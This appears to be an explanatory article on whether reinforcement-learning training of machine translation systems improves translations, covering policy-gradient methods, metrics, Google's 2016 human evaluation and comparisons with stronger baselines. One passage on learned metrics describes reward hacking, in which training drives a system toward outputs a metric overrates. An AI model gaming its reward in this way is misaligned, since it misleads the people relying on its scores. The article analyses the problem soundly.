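# Do reinforcement-learning gains in machine translation survive strong baselines and human evaluation?

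## How translation systems are trained on a reward and how they are scored

Most current machine translation systems are neural networks that learn from large collections of human-translated sentences and write a translation one word at a time. Since 2015, researchers have often added a second stage of training based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The system translates a whole sentence, an automatic metric scores the translation, and the training procedure makes high-scoring translations more likely. Papers that add this stage usually report higher scores afterwards, but it is harder to establish whether the translations are also better.

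### Training on reference translations

The standard first stage is maximum-likelihood training. Let $x$ be a source sentence and $y = y_1, \dots, y_N$ a human translation of it (the reference). A system with parameters $\theta$ gives a probability to each possible next word, given the source and the words so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

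Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the sum of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all sentence pairs in the training data. The units are often fragments of words, or tokens, but the mathematics is the same.

The trained system then has to choose one translation from a vast number of possible ones. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at each step. That word can rule out a better sentence, so most systems use beam search, which keeps the $k$ most probable partial translations, extends each by a word, and again keeps the best $k$. The computation grows in proportion to $k$. Plain beam search also favours short outputs, because every further word adds a negative number to the log-probability. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the log-probability by $\left(\frac{5+|y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$,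 where $|y|$ is the output's length and $\alpha$ is a constant they tuned on development data. Such choices change a system's output without changing its training, so a fair comparison of two training methods has to tune them for both.

### Two complaints about maximum likelihood

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) argued for going further. Their first objection was that, in training, the network predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but in use it has only its own. One mistake puts it in a context that did not occur in training, which leads to more mistakes. They called this exposure bias. An older remedy mixed the system's own words into the context but kept the reference's next word as the target, which can make the target wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the system has written "I took a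 walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again.

The other complaint is that the training loss counts errors word by word, while researchers judge the finished system with a metric such as BLEU, which compares a whole output with a reference. Ordinary gradient-based training cannot use BLEU directly because a count of matching word sequences has no useful derivative. Wu and colleagues add that maximum likelihood does not rank wrong outputs. A nearly correct translation and gibberish are both absent from the training data, though the nearly correct one should be more probable.

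This second complaint rests on the assumption that the goal is to raise the metric. Where the metric does not track translation quality, training on it removes the mismatch between training and scoring but may widen the one between scores and quality.

### The expected reward and the REINFORCE update

Both complaints suggest letting the system write its own translations in training and scoring them whole. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for output $y$, for instance its similarity to the reference. The new objective is the average reward over everything the system might write:

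$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words and sentences of ten to thirty words, the number of possible outputs is ten thousand raised to the power of the length. But its gradient has a convenient form. Only $p_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$,

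$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the system's own outputs, and one can estimate an average by sampling. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method (a "policy" here is just the system's probability distribution over outputs), draws one translation $y$, scores it, and updates with step size $\eta$:

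$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The update only multiplies by the reward and never differentiates it, so the reward can be BLEU, the output of another neural network, or a person's rating. The reward is a single number for the whole sentence, so if nineteen of twenty words are right and the reward is high, the update also raises the probability of the wrong word.

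Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that reward training fails from a random start because an untrained system never samples an output with a reward above zero, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore begin with a system already trained by maximum likelihood. Ranzato and colleagues switched gradually, applying REINFORCE first to the last two or three words of each sentence and later to more of it. Wu and colleagues kept the maximum-likelihood objective alongside the reward, with a weight of 0.017. In practice, then, reward training refines an already trained system, and researchers measure its gain against a system that was not refined this way.

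### Subtracting the mean reward

Rewards such as BLEU run from 0 to 1, so the update above raises the probability of every translation the system samples, though it raises bad ones by less. Over very many samples, the translations with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the others, because probabilities must sum to one. With one sample at a time, the update is very noisy.

The usual cure is to subtract an average reward $b$ and multiply by $r(y) - b$ instead. The literature calls $b$ a reward baseline. As long as $b$ does not depend on the translation just sampled, the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, since

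$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the baseline $b$ from the reward changes the individual training step, which now makes a below-average translation less likely. Implementations compute $b$ differently. Wu and colleagues averaged the rewards of 15 samples for the same source sentence, Kiegeland and Kreutzer kept a running average of past rewards, and Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict the reward from the network's internal state.

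### Minimum risk training

A close relative, minimum risk training (MRT), works on a set of translations at once. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought it to neural systems from the older statistical ones. For each source sentence they draw up to 100 outputs, discard duplicates and add the reference. Call this set $S$. Within it they rescale the system's probabilities,

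$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

and training minimises the expected loss $\sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y)$, where the loss $\Delta$ is the reward with its sign reversed. The exponent $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in beam search) sets how sharp $Q$ is. Near zero it treats all members of the set almost alike, and a large value concentrates on those the system already prefers.

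Shen and colleagues illustrate the objective with three candidate translations whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A system that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 favours the worst candidate and has an expected loss of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the expected loss to −0.83.

In the gradient, each output's multiplier is $\alpha\, Q(y \mid x)$ times (its reward minus the set's $Q$-weighted mean reward), so mean-reward subtraction is built in. But the rescaling makes MRT's updates biased estimates of the expected-reward gradient, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer acknowledge.

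### GRPO

The method most common in recent work with language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and computes for each an advantage:

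$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in output $i$ has the same multiplier, $A_i$. The objective keeps the system from changing too fast in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so an update gains nothing by pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. It also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the system's distribution drifts from that of a reference model, usually the system before reward training.

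An example shows how the three multipliers differ. The German source is *Der Zug hat wegen des Sturms zwei Stunden Verspätung*, and the reference translation is "The train is two hours late because of the storm." The rewards are invented, but a metric based on shared word sequences could plausibly rank the outputs this way.

| Sampled translation | Reward (multiplier under plain REINFORCE) | With the mean subtracted | GRPO advantage |
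|---|---|---|---|
| The train is running two hours late because of the storm. | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| Owing to the storm, the train has a two-hour delay. | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| The train is two hours late. | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| The train had a storm of two hours. | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

Plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of all four outputs, even the last, which is nonsense. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 pushes the first and third up and the other two down. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.29, which leaves these directions unchanged. MRT would push in the same directions if the four outputs were equally probable and its set didn't include the reference.

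Training makes the good translation in the second row less likely because its wording differs from the reference, and it makes the translation in the third row more likely even though it leaves out the storm. A better update rule does not help with this, because every one of these methods treats the reward as correct. *DeepSeekMath* itself says that algorithms are needed that can handle a noisy reward.

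Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the GRPO column would be exactly the same if the four rewards had been 0.54, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.46. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases that a smaller spread within a group leads to larger advantages. In translation, four nearly equivalent sentences whose metric scores differ only slightly, and perhaps by chance, can therefore drive as strong an update as four that clearly differ in quality. When all the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty is left, as Attia and Fikri (2026) point out in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. Plain REINFORCE with a constant positive reward would keep raising the probability of whatever the system sampled.

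### BLEU and its sentence-level stand-ins

In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a metric that counts how many of a translation's word sequences, of one to four words, also occur in a human reference. Each reference word can match only once. The output "the the the the the the the" therefore scores 2 out of 7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", where a naive count would give it 7 out of 7. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions $p_1, \dots, p_4$ and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

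$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the output and $r$ is the total length of the references. The original scale runs from 0 to 1, but most papers multiply scores by 100. Papineni and colleagues meant the metric for whole test sets and knew that it misjudges single sentences. For example, an output with "East Asian economy" loses points if the references all have "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out when comparing systems over many sentences, but a reward applies to one sentence at a time, so the errors don't cancel out.

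BLEU can also be zero for a single sentence even when many of its words are right. If no four-word sequence matches, $p_4$ is zero, and so is the whole score. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven fixes, such as replacing the zero with a small constant or adding one to the counts. Wu and colleagues instead used their own score, GLEU, as the reward. It pools all sequences of one to four words, computes the share of the output's sequences found in the reference and the share of the reference's found in the output, and takes the lower of the two. Others use chrF or its variant chrF++, which rely mainly on matching character sequences and so give partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) uses chrF as the quality reward for legal texts. All these scores measure overlap with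 a reference translation, so a rise in BLEU after training on GLEU is hardly independent evidence that the translations improved.

### Learned metrics and quality estimation

A learned metric is a neural model trained to predict human ratings of translations. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a pretrained multilingual network to turn the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a smaller network to map a combination of these to a score. One version is trained to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human one. Because the vectors reflect meaning as well as wording, such a metric can credit a paraphrase like the one in the second row of the table. Google's MetricX is trained on two kinds of human score, one after the other. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) also describes adding artificial bad examples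 to the training data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary rating data contain too few examples like these.

That precaution points to the main risk of using a learned metric as a reward. The metric is reliable, at best, on the kind of output that people have rated. Training pushes the system toward whatever scores highest, which may include outputs that the metric overrates, a problem called reward hacking. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job and can fail in the same ways, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Some developers now use several scores instead of one overall score. In the *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the reward is a weighted combination of scores for accuracy, fluency, cultural appropriateness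 and other criteria.

Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source and the translation, without a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes reference-free COMET as the same design as the reference-based version, with the reference left out of the input. When quality estimation is used as a reward, any text in the source language can become training material, and *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) uses it this way. However, the score no longer depends on a human-written translation known to be good.

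### Back-translation

A simpler alternative to reward training is to give the system more data. Translated sentence pairs are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful. In back-translation, researchers use a reverse system to translate target-language sentences into the source language, then add the resulting pairs to ordinary maximum-likelihood training. The system learns to produce the human-written text from the machine-translated input, although Attia and Fikri warn that a poor reverse system still passes errors on. They use single-language text for reward training instead. Their system translates English into another language and back, and the reward is the similarity of the result to the original English. If a reward-trained system has used extra single-language text, a fair comparison requires a baseline that has used it too.

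### Human evaluation

In side-by-side scoring, a rater sees the source with the outputs of two or more systems and scores each output on a fixed scale. Raters can also score translations one at a time. Papineni and colleagues had judges rate each translation from 1 to 5, with the five versions of a sentence scattered among the others. In direct assessment, for many years the usual method at the annual WMT translation contest, raters, mostly non-experts, give a score from 0 to 100. In pairwise preference, raters only choose the better of two outputs. This avoids the problem that some raters are stricter than others, but it doesn't record how much better the chosen output is. A rater who can't read the source can judge little besides fluency, and will accept a fluent sentence that has the wrong meaning.

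In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators mark each error with its type and severity, and the score is calculated from these errors rather than from an overall impression. In the version Juraska and colleagues describe, a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so lower totals are better. Rei and colleagues used an in-house variant that adds a 10-point class for critical errors, adjusts for sentence length and subtracts the result from 100, so higher scores are better. In ESA, a more recent protocol, experts mark errors and their severity and then give a score from 0 to 100.

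### The claim and the checks on it

The question is whether reward training makes a translation system better than it would otherwise have been. As early as 2016, Google's researchers reported that reward training had raised BLEU without a matching gain in human evaluation. The least expensive check is to strengthen the comparison system, with a better architecture, better-tuned decoding or a better training loss, and see how much of the gain is left. Adding back-translated or other single-language text to both systems' training data tests whether the reward supplies anything that more data would not. Training with an uninformative reward, such as the same number for every output, shows whether the gain came from the reward at all. If it did, scoring with a held-out metric, one used neither as the reward nor to select the system, helps to distinguish better translation from reward hacking.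 The last check is human evaluation, which is the slowest and most expensive, but all automatic scores are substitutes for it.

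## Google's 2016 system: higher BLEU, no gain for human raters

In 2016, Google's researchers were building a neural successor to the company's phrase-based translator, which translated short stretches of words and fitted them together. Reward training was an optional last step in building the new system. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the same English–French systems with BLEU and with human raters, reward training raised the BLEU score but did not improve the human ratings.

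### The refinement step

They began with maximum-likelihood training on 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. The English–French network took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Once it had stopped improving, they switched to the mixed objective, which combined the GLEU reward, minus its mean over 15 samples, with the likelihood term at a weight of 0.017. Despite this small weight, the likelihood term was comparable in size to the reward, because GLEU never exceeds 1 while log-probabilities add up over a sentence. On the English–French development data, the network's log-probability averaged about −1.46 per token, or roughly −44 for a 30-token sentence, which becomes −0.74 after weighting. The likelihood term therefore limited how far training on GLEU could move the system away from the human references.

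Refining the English–French network took 400,000 steps, or about three days, and ended when BLEU on the development data stopped rising. The first stage of training used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network to prevent overfitting, but the refinement stage did not, for unspecified technical reasons. Wu and colleagues report no comparison system that continued maximum-likelihood training without dropout for another three days, so the longer training or the removal of dropout may explain part of the change in BLEU.

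### The BLEU scores

| Test set and system | Before reward training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | +0.97 |
| English–French, eight-model ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 | +0.81 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | −0.07 |
| English–German, eight-model ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 | +0.10 |

The single-model scores are averages over eight training runs. An ensemble combines the predictions of all eight networks into one translation.

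The French gain probably didn't come from one lucky run, because even the best of the eight maximum-likelihood models scored 39.37, 0.55 below the average refined model. In German, the refined models gained about 0.4 BLEU on the development data but lost slightly on the test data. Since the researchers used development BLEU to decide when to stop, some of that 0.4 may be due to selection. The French gain also partly overlapped with the earlier gain from better-tuned decoding, which the next section discusses along with stronger comparison systems.

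### What the raters saw

For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues showed raters four French translations of each of 500 English sentences, side by side. The translations were the output of a strong phrase-based system, the output of the neural ensemble before and after reward training, and the human reference. Raters fluent in both languages scored each translation from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). A 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning but might contain grammatical mistakes, and a 2 meant that significant parts were missing.

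| Translation | BLEU | Mean rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

With reward training, BLEU rose by 0.81, but the mean human rating fell by 0.02. The researchers concluded that reward training may have improved the metric without improving the translations, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data, which were a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public datasets. The paper's headline result, about 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system, comes from those experiments, so reward training did not contribute to it.

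Google's researchers offered three possible explanations for the lack of improvement in human ratings: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

### Were 500 sentences too few?

Wu and colleagues give the mean ratings without confidence intervals, but one can work out approximate intervals by making an assumption about the ratings. Each sentence has a rating before and a rating after reward training, hence a difference. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these 500 differences, the 95% interval around the observed mean difference is

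$$-0.02 \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{500}}$$

Whether that interval is narrow enough depends on how large a gain to expect. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural ensemble raised BLEU by 3.35 and the mean rating by 0.59, or 0.176 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have raised the mean rating by about 0.14.

| Assumed spread $s$ | 95% interval for the change in rating | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.14 | Sentences needed for an 80% chance |
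|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.11 to +0.07 | 89% | about 390 |
| 1.5 points | −0.15 to +0.11 | 57% | about 870 |
| 2 points | −0.20 to +0.16 | 36% | about 1,540 |

If the spread was 1 point, the evaluation was large enough to detect a gain of 0.14, and its result is evidence against one. If the spread was 2 points, the evaluation would have missed such a gain about two times in three. The interval excludes the predicted gain of 0.14 only if the spread is below about 1.86.

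Later rating studies help to narrow down the spread. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) collected ratings on a similar seven-point scale from professional translators. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, put the standard deviation of single ratings from that collection at about 26 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is about 1.6 on Google's scale. For two ratings with that standard deviation and a correlation of $\rho$, the difference has a standard deviation of

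$$s = 1.6\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

A spread of 2 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, and a spread of 1 point to about 0.8. Google's two ensembles shared an architecture, training data and a first stage of training, so they must often have produced similar sentences with similar ratings. This makes a spread closer to 1 point more plausible. A correlation above about one third would exclude +0.14.

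But the formula also treats the 500 differences as independent, which is optimistic. A rater who likes one system's style will favour it in many sentences, and adding sentences from the same rater doesn't average this out. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of sample sizes in language research, warns that calculations which treat all raters as identical can overstate the chance of finding a real difference. In its simulations, a typical design of 100 items with three ratings each was too small to detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, even when ratings varied little. That difference would be 0.3 on Google's scale, twice the gain in question. Google used five times as many sentences, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many people rated each one.

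Wei and colleagues analysed about 4,000 comparisons between systems at Microsoft, with about 600 judgements per system. For English–French, the difference had to be at least 3.8 points out of 100, or 0.23 on Google's scale, for 95% of comparisons to reach statistical significance. Their test did not pair the ratings sentence by sentence, so a side-by-side design should detect smaller differences, though 0.14 might still be hard to detect.

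Individual ratings could also be plainly wrong. One source sentence describes a woman "spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". The phrase-based French translation has grammatical errors, and its masculine endings suggest that the dog walker was trapped, not the woman. It received a 6, while the human reference received a 5. Wu and colleagues print this example and disagree with the rating. Random mistakes like this widen the spread of scores and make a real gain harder to see, but they do not favour either neural system.

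### Was the BLEU gain too small to notice?

The +0.14 prediction for reward training is unreliable because it rests on a single comparison between two very different kinds of system, and BLEU is poor at such comparisons. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015), a set of lecture notes, points to earlier evidence that BLEU underestimates systems that are not phrase-based. If it did so here, the neural system's real advantage was more than 3.35 BLEU, each BLEU point corresponded to less than 0.176 rating points, and the prediction is too high.

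A given difference in BLEU does not correspond to a fixed difference in human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that human raters judged the two systems to be of similar quality in about a quarter of the pairs that were 3 to 5 BLEU apart. Google's raters also had less room to score a further improvement higher, since the human references averaged only 4.82, 0.36 above the neural ensemble.

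A larger body of evidence comes from Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, who compared metric differences with human rankings for 6,530 pairs of systems. Across all of them, a lead of 0.78 BLEU picked the system that people preferred about 60% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. On that record, an increase of 0.81 is weak evidence of any improvement, and it would be unsurprising if raters saw none. (The German ensemble's 0.10 is below the 0.27 at which BLEU does no better than the coin.)

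However, the average combines two very different cases. A lead of 2 BLEU agreed with human raters about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. This further weakens the +0.14, because its conversion rate comes from an unrelated pair. It also seems to count in favour of reward training, since the refined ensemble was a new version of the old one, and BLEU agrees with raters most often in such comparisons.

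That inference fails if reward training differs from ordinary development, as it probably does. A better architecture or cleaner data usually raises BLEU by improving translation, whereas Google's reward training optimized word overlap directly. Kocmi and colleagues advise caution when evaluating with a metric also used in training, because the scores may be inflated. Their 90% figure therefore can't be applied to a system trained on GLEU and scored with BLEU.

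### Does higher BLEU mean better translation?

The third explanation has the most direct support, though not from an experiment on reward training. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the best English–German system of the 2019 WMT contest in two versions. They made the main design choices for one version by BLEU against ordinary references, and for the other by BLEU against references that linguists had reworded as much as possible.

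The rewording was meant to correct a bias towards literal translation. Human translators often stay close to the word order of the source and choose the most common equivalents, so an overlap metric favours systems that do the same. For "You have to tip your cap", the system tuned on ordinary references produced *Sie müssen Ihre Kappe kippen*, which means physically tilting a cap. The system tuned on reworded references produced *Man muss den Hut ziehen*, the German idiom for showing respect. The researchers found that stock phrases such as *Er sagte, dass* ("He said that") contributed to the first system's higher BLEU.

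On the 2019 test set, the system tuned on ordinary references scored 45.0 BLEU and the other 39.8. Professional linguists rated 1,000 sentences from each on a scale of 0 to 6, much like Google's, and gave the system with higher BLEU an average of 4.27 and the other 4.72. Each sentence had only one rating, but a difference of 0.45 over 1,000 sentences is far too large to be noise at any of the spreads assumed above. A separate group judged fluency without seeing the source and preferred the system with lower BLEU in 63.8% of cases and the other in 27.2%.

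Freitag and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. They selected components and adjusted the weights of a final step that reranks 50 candidate translations. The two systems therefore differ in several ways. For example, only the one tuned on ordinary references uses an ensemble of four models. The researchers based these choices on the metric, so the comparison is a fair test of developing a system by BLEU, but it doesn't show how much of the loss came from any one component. It also covers only one language pair.

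Still, GLEU, like BLEU, counts overlap with reference translations, and reward training can adjust every parameter of the network to exploit it. The mismatch has since appeared under reward training as well. In *TAT-R1* (2025), adding BLEU to a COMET reward raised Chinese–English BLEU from 22.32 to 25.08 but markedly lowered scores on COMET and similar metrics. Some recent work accordingly gives BLEU a minor role. For example, *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) leaves it out of the reward and reports it only as a secondary metric.

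Extrapolating from Freitag's systems, as crudely as from Google's phrase-based one, suggests that a gain of 0.81 BLEU would lower the rating by about 0.07 points. Google's interval contains this loss whether the spread is 1 point or 2, but it contains the gain of 0.14 only if the spread is 2. The ratings are thus at least as compatible with slightly worse translations as with slightly better ones.

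### No detected gain

The ratings rule out a large improvement, but not a small one. Even at the widest spread considered, the upper limit on the improvement is +0.16, about a quarter of the 0.59 points that separated the neural system from the phrase-based one. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) makes the general point that a tie in a small sample may be a Type II error, meaning that the test missed a real difference.

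Showing that there is no gain requires a different design. Researchers must choose in advance the smallest gain that would matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If that gain were 0.05 points and the interval could extend no more than 0.05 on either side, the evaluation would need about 1,500 sentences at a spread of 1 point and over 6,100 at a spread of 2. Google's 500 sentences were too few to show that reward training does nothing for translation.

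Google could reasonably drop the step, since it added three days to a six-day training run and had no demonstrated benefit for readers. But that decision concerned only one reward and was based on ratings for one language pair. In later evaluations, people sometimes preferred reward-trained systems. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* reports such a preference for the language with the largest metric gain among the four it tested. Google has since returned to the method. In the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its translation team trains a model on a mixture of rewards, mostly learned metrics, and professional translators found fewer or less serious errors in its output than in the original Gemma 3 model's for most language pairs. But the team had also fine-tuned the model on new translation data before the reward stage, so the human evaluation does not show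 how much each stage contributed.

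## Comparing with stronger architectures, decoding and training losses

Google's human evaluation tested whether a higher BLEU score meant a better translation. A separate question is how much of the BLEU gain came from reward training, since a weak comparison system makes any gain larger.

### Gains over weak and strong systems

Translation networks improved quickly between 2015 and 2018, so the papers of those years offer a rough test of whether reinforcement-learning gains survive stronger baselines. Ranzato and colleagues and Shen and colleagues used small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) also used recurrent networks, but added a second network, the critic, which sees the reference and estimates how much reward each possible next word will lead to. *Classical Structured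 Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) mostly used convolutional networks and a variant of MRT called Risk. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied REINFORCE to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. All five papers used a form of BLEU as both the reward and the final score.

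| Study | Language pair and network | Comparison system | After reward training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | German–English, small recurrent (greedy search) | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | German–English, convolutional encoder | 21.46 | 22.45 | +0.99 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | German–English, recurrent encoder | 27.56 | 28.53 | +0.97 |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | English–French, recurrent | 30.71 | 31.13 | +0.42 |
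| Shen and colleagues | Chinese–English, recurrent (mean of five test sets) | 31.75 | 38.14 | +6.39 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–French, recurrent | 29.88 | 31.30 | +1.42 |
| Shen and colleagues | English–German, recurrent | 16.45 | 18.02 | +1.57 |
| Edunov and colleagues | German–English, convolutional | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
| Edunov and colleagues | English–French, convolutional | 40.58 | 40.95 | +0.37 |
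| Wu, Tian and colleagues | English–German, Transformer | 27.02 | 27.48 | +0.46 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | English–Chinese, Transformer | 34.12 | 34.63 | +0.51 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | Chinese–English, Transformer | 24.29 | 25.04 | +0.75 |

Within a language pair, the gain mostly shrinks as the comparison system gets stronger. For German–English, where all the papers used TED talk transcripts, the gain falls from 2.99 BLEU to 0.61 as the comparison system's score rises from 17.74 to 32.23.

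This trend is only suggestive, because the rows differ in more than the strength of the network. Training sets range from about 153,000 sentence pairs to more than 35 million. Some scores ignore capitalization and others don't, and Shen and colleagues' Chinese–English test sets have four references per sentence, which makes matches easier. Google's English–French gain of 0.97 over a comparison score of 38.95 also doesn't fit the trend.

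The Chinese–English gain of 6.39 is far larger than any other. Shen and colleagues suggest that it comes from the four references and from the greater distance between Chinese and English, which gives sentence-level training more to correct. The Transformer results allow a rough check of the second reason. The two Chinese directions gained 0.51 and 0.75, not much more than the 0.46 for English–German, so language distance probably explains little of a six-point gain. The weak comparison system may explain more. It scored below Moses, an older phrase-based system, on two of the six Chinese–English datasets. In English–French, a simple method of filling in words missing from the vocabulary raised the MRT system's score from 31.30 to 34.23, about twice the gain from MRT itself.

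Edunov and colleagues provide better evidence because they applied the same loss, Risk, to weak and strong systems. On German–English, Risk raised the score of a one-layer recurrent network, rebuilt from earlier work, by 2.75, from 23.93 to 26.68. Their own convolutional network started at 32.23 and gained 0.61. But the weak system had only five epochs (passes through the data) of maximum-likelihood training with one optimiser, followed by ten epochs of Risk with another, so some of its gain may come from longer training with a better optimiser. In the cleaner English–French experiment, adding self-attention, a component of the Transformer, raised the comparison system from 40.58 to 41.02, and the gain from Risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20.

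The early gains may have been real even though they shrink in stronger systems, because any improvement is harder to find in a system that is already good. At this level, self-attention itself added only 0.44 BLEU. The English–French result shows that the two improvements overlap. The system with both scored 41.22, but would have scored about 41.4 if the improvements had been independent.

### Greedy search and beam search

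The first row of the table reports results with greedy search. Bahdanau and colleagues report both greedy and beam search results, and they estimated Ranzato and colleagues' beam-search scores from a published graph.

| Training method and data | Gain with greedy search | Gain with beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Ranzato's gradual REINFORCE, German–English | +2.99 | about +1.6 |
| Plain REINFORCE, German–English | +1.59 | −0.11 |
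| Actor-critic, German–English | +2.33 | +0.99 |
| Actor-critic plus likelihood, German–English, recurrent encoder | +1.67 | +0.97 |
| Actor-critic plus likelihood, English–French | +1.52 | +0.42 |
| REINFORCE with critic plus likelihood, English–French | +0.50 | −0.34 |

Every gain is smaller with beam search, and two of the six become losses. A plausible reason is that beam search and reward training correct some of the same mistakes, so a system that already uses one benefits less from the other. Beam search keeps alternatives open after a badly chosen word, while reward training makes the system less likely to choose that word.

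The greedy comparison still matters when speed is important, because Ranzato and colleagues report that their reward-trained system with greedy search runs at least ten times faster than a maximum-likelihood system with a beam of ten. It also scored slightly higher, at 20.73 BLEU against roughly 20.3. But that lead depended on which maximum-likelihood system it was compared with. Bahdanau and colleagues used a similar design and the same data, and their maximum-likelihood system scored 1.6 BLEU higher than Ranzato and colleagues' maximum-likelihood system with greedy search, and reached 21.46 with beam search.

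### Google's tuned decoder

Beam search has settings of its own, and Wu and colleagues at Google measured how far they affect the gain. One is $\alpha$, the strength of length normalisation. The other, $\beta$, sets the strength of a coverage penalty, which discourages the system from leaving out parts of the source. When the network produces target word $j$, it gives each source word $i$ an attention weight $p_{i,j}$, a measure of how much it draws on that word. The decoder adds to a translation's score

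$$\beta \sum_{i} \log\left(\min\left(\sum_{j} p_{i,j},\; 1\right)\right)$$

If a source word receives a total attention of 1 or more over the whole translation, its term is zero. A word with a total of 0.1 contributes $\beta \log 0.1$, or about $-2.3\beta$, which lowers the score of a translation that skips the word relative to one that covers it.

The researchers tried 36 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the English–French development data, for models before and after reward training.

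| Decoder setting | Before reward training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | 30.3 | 32.0 | +1.7 |
| Best setting with length normalisation only | 31.2 | 32.2 | +1.0 |
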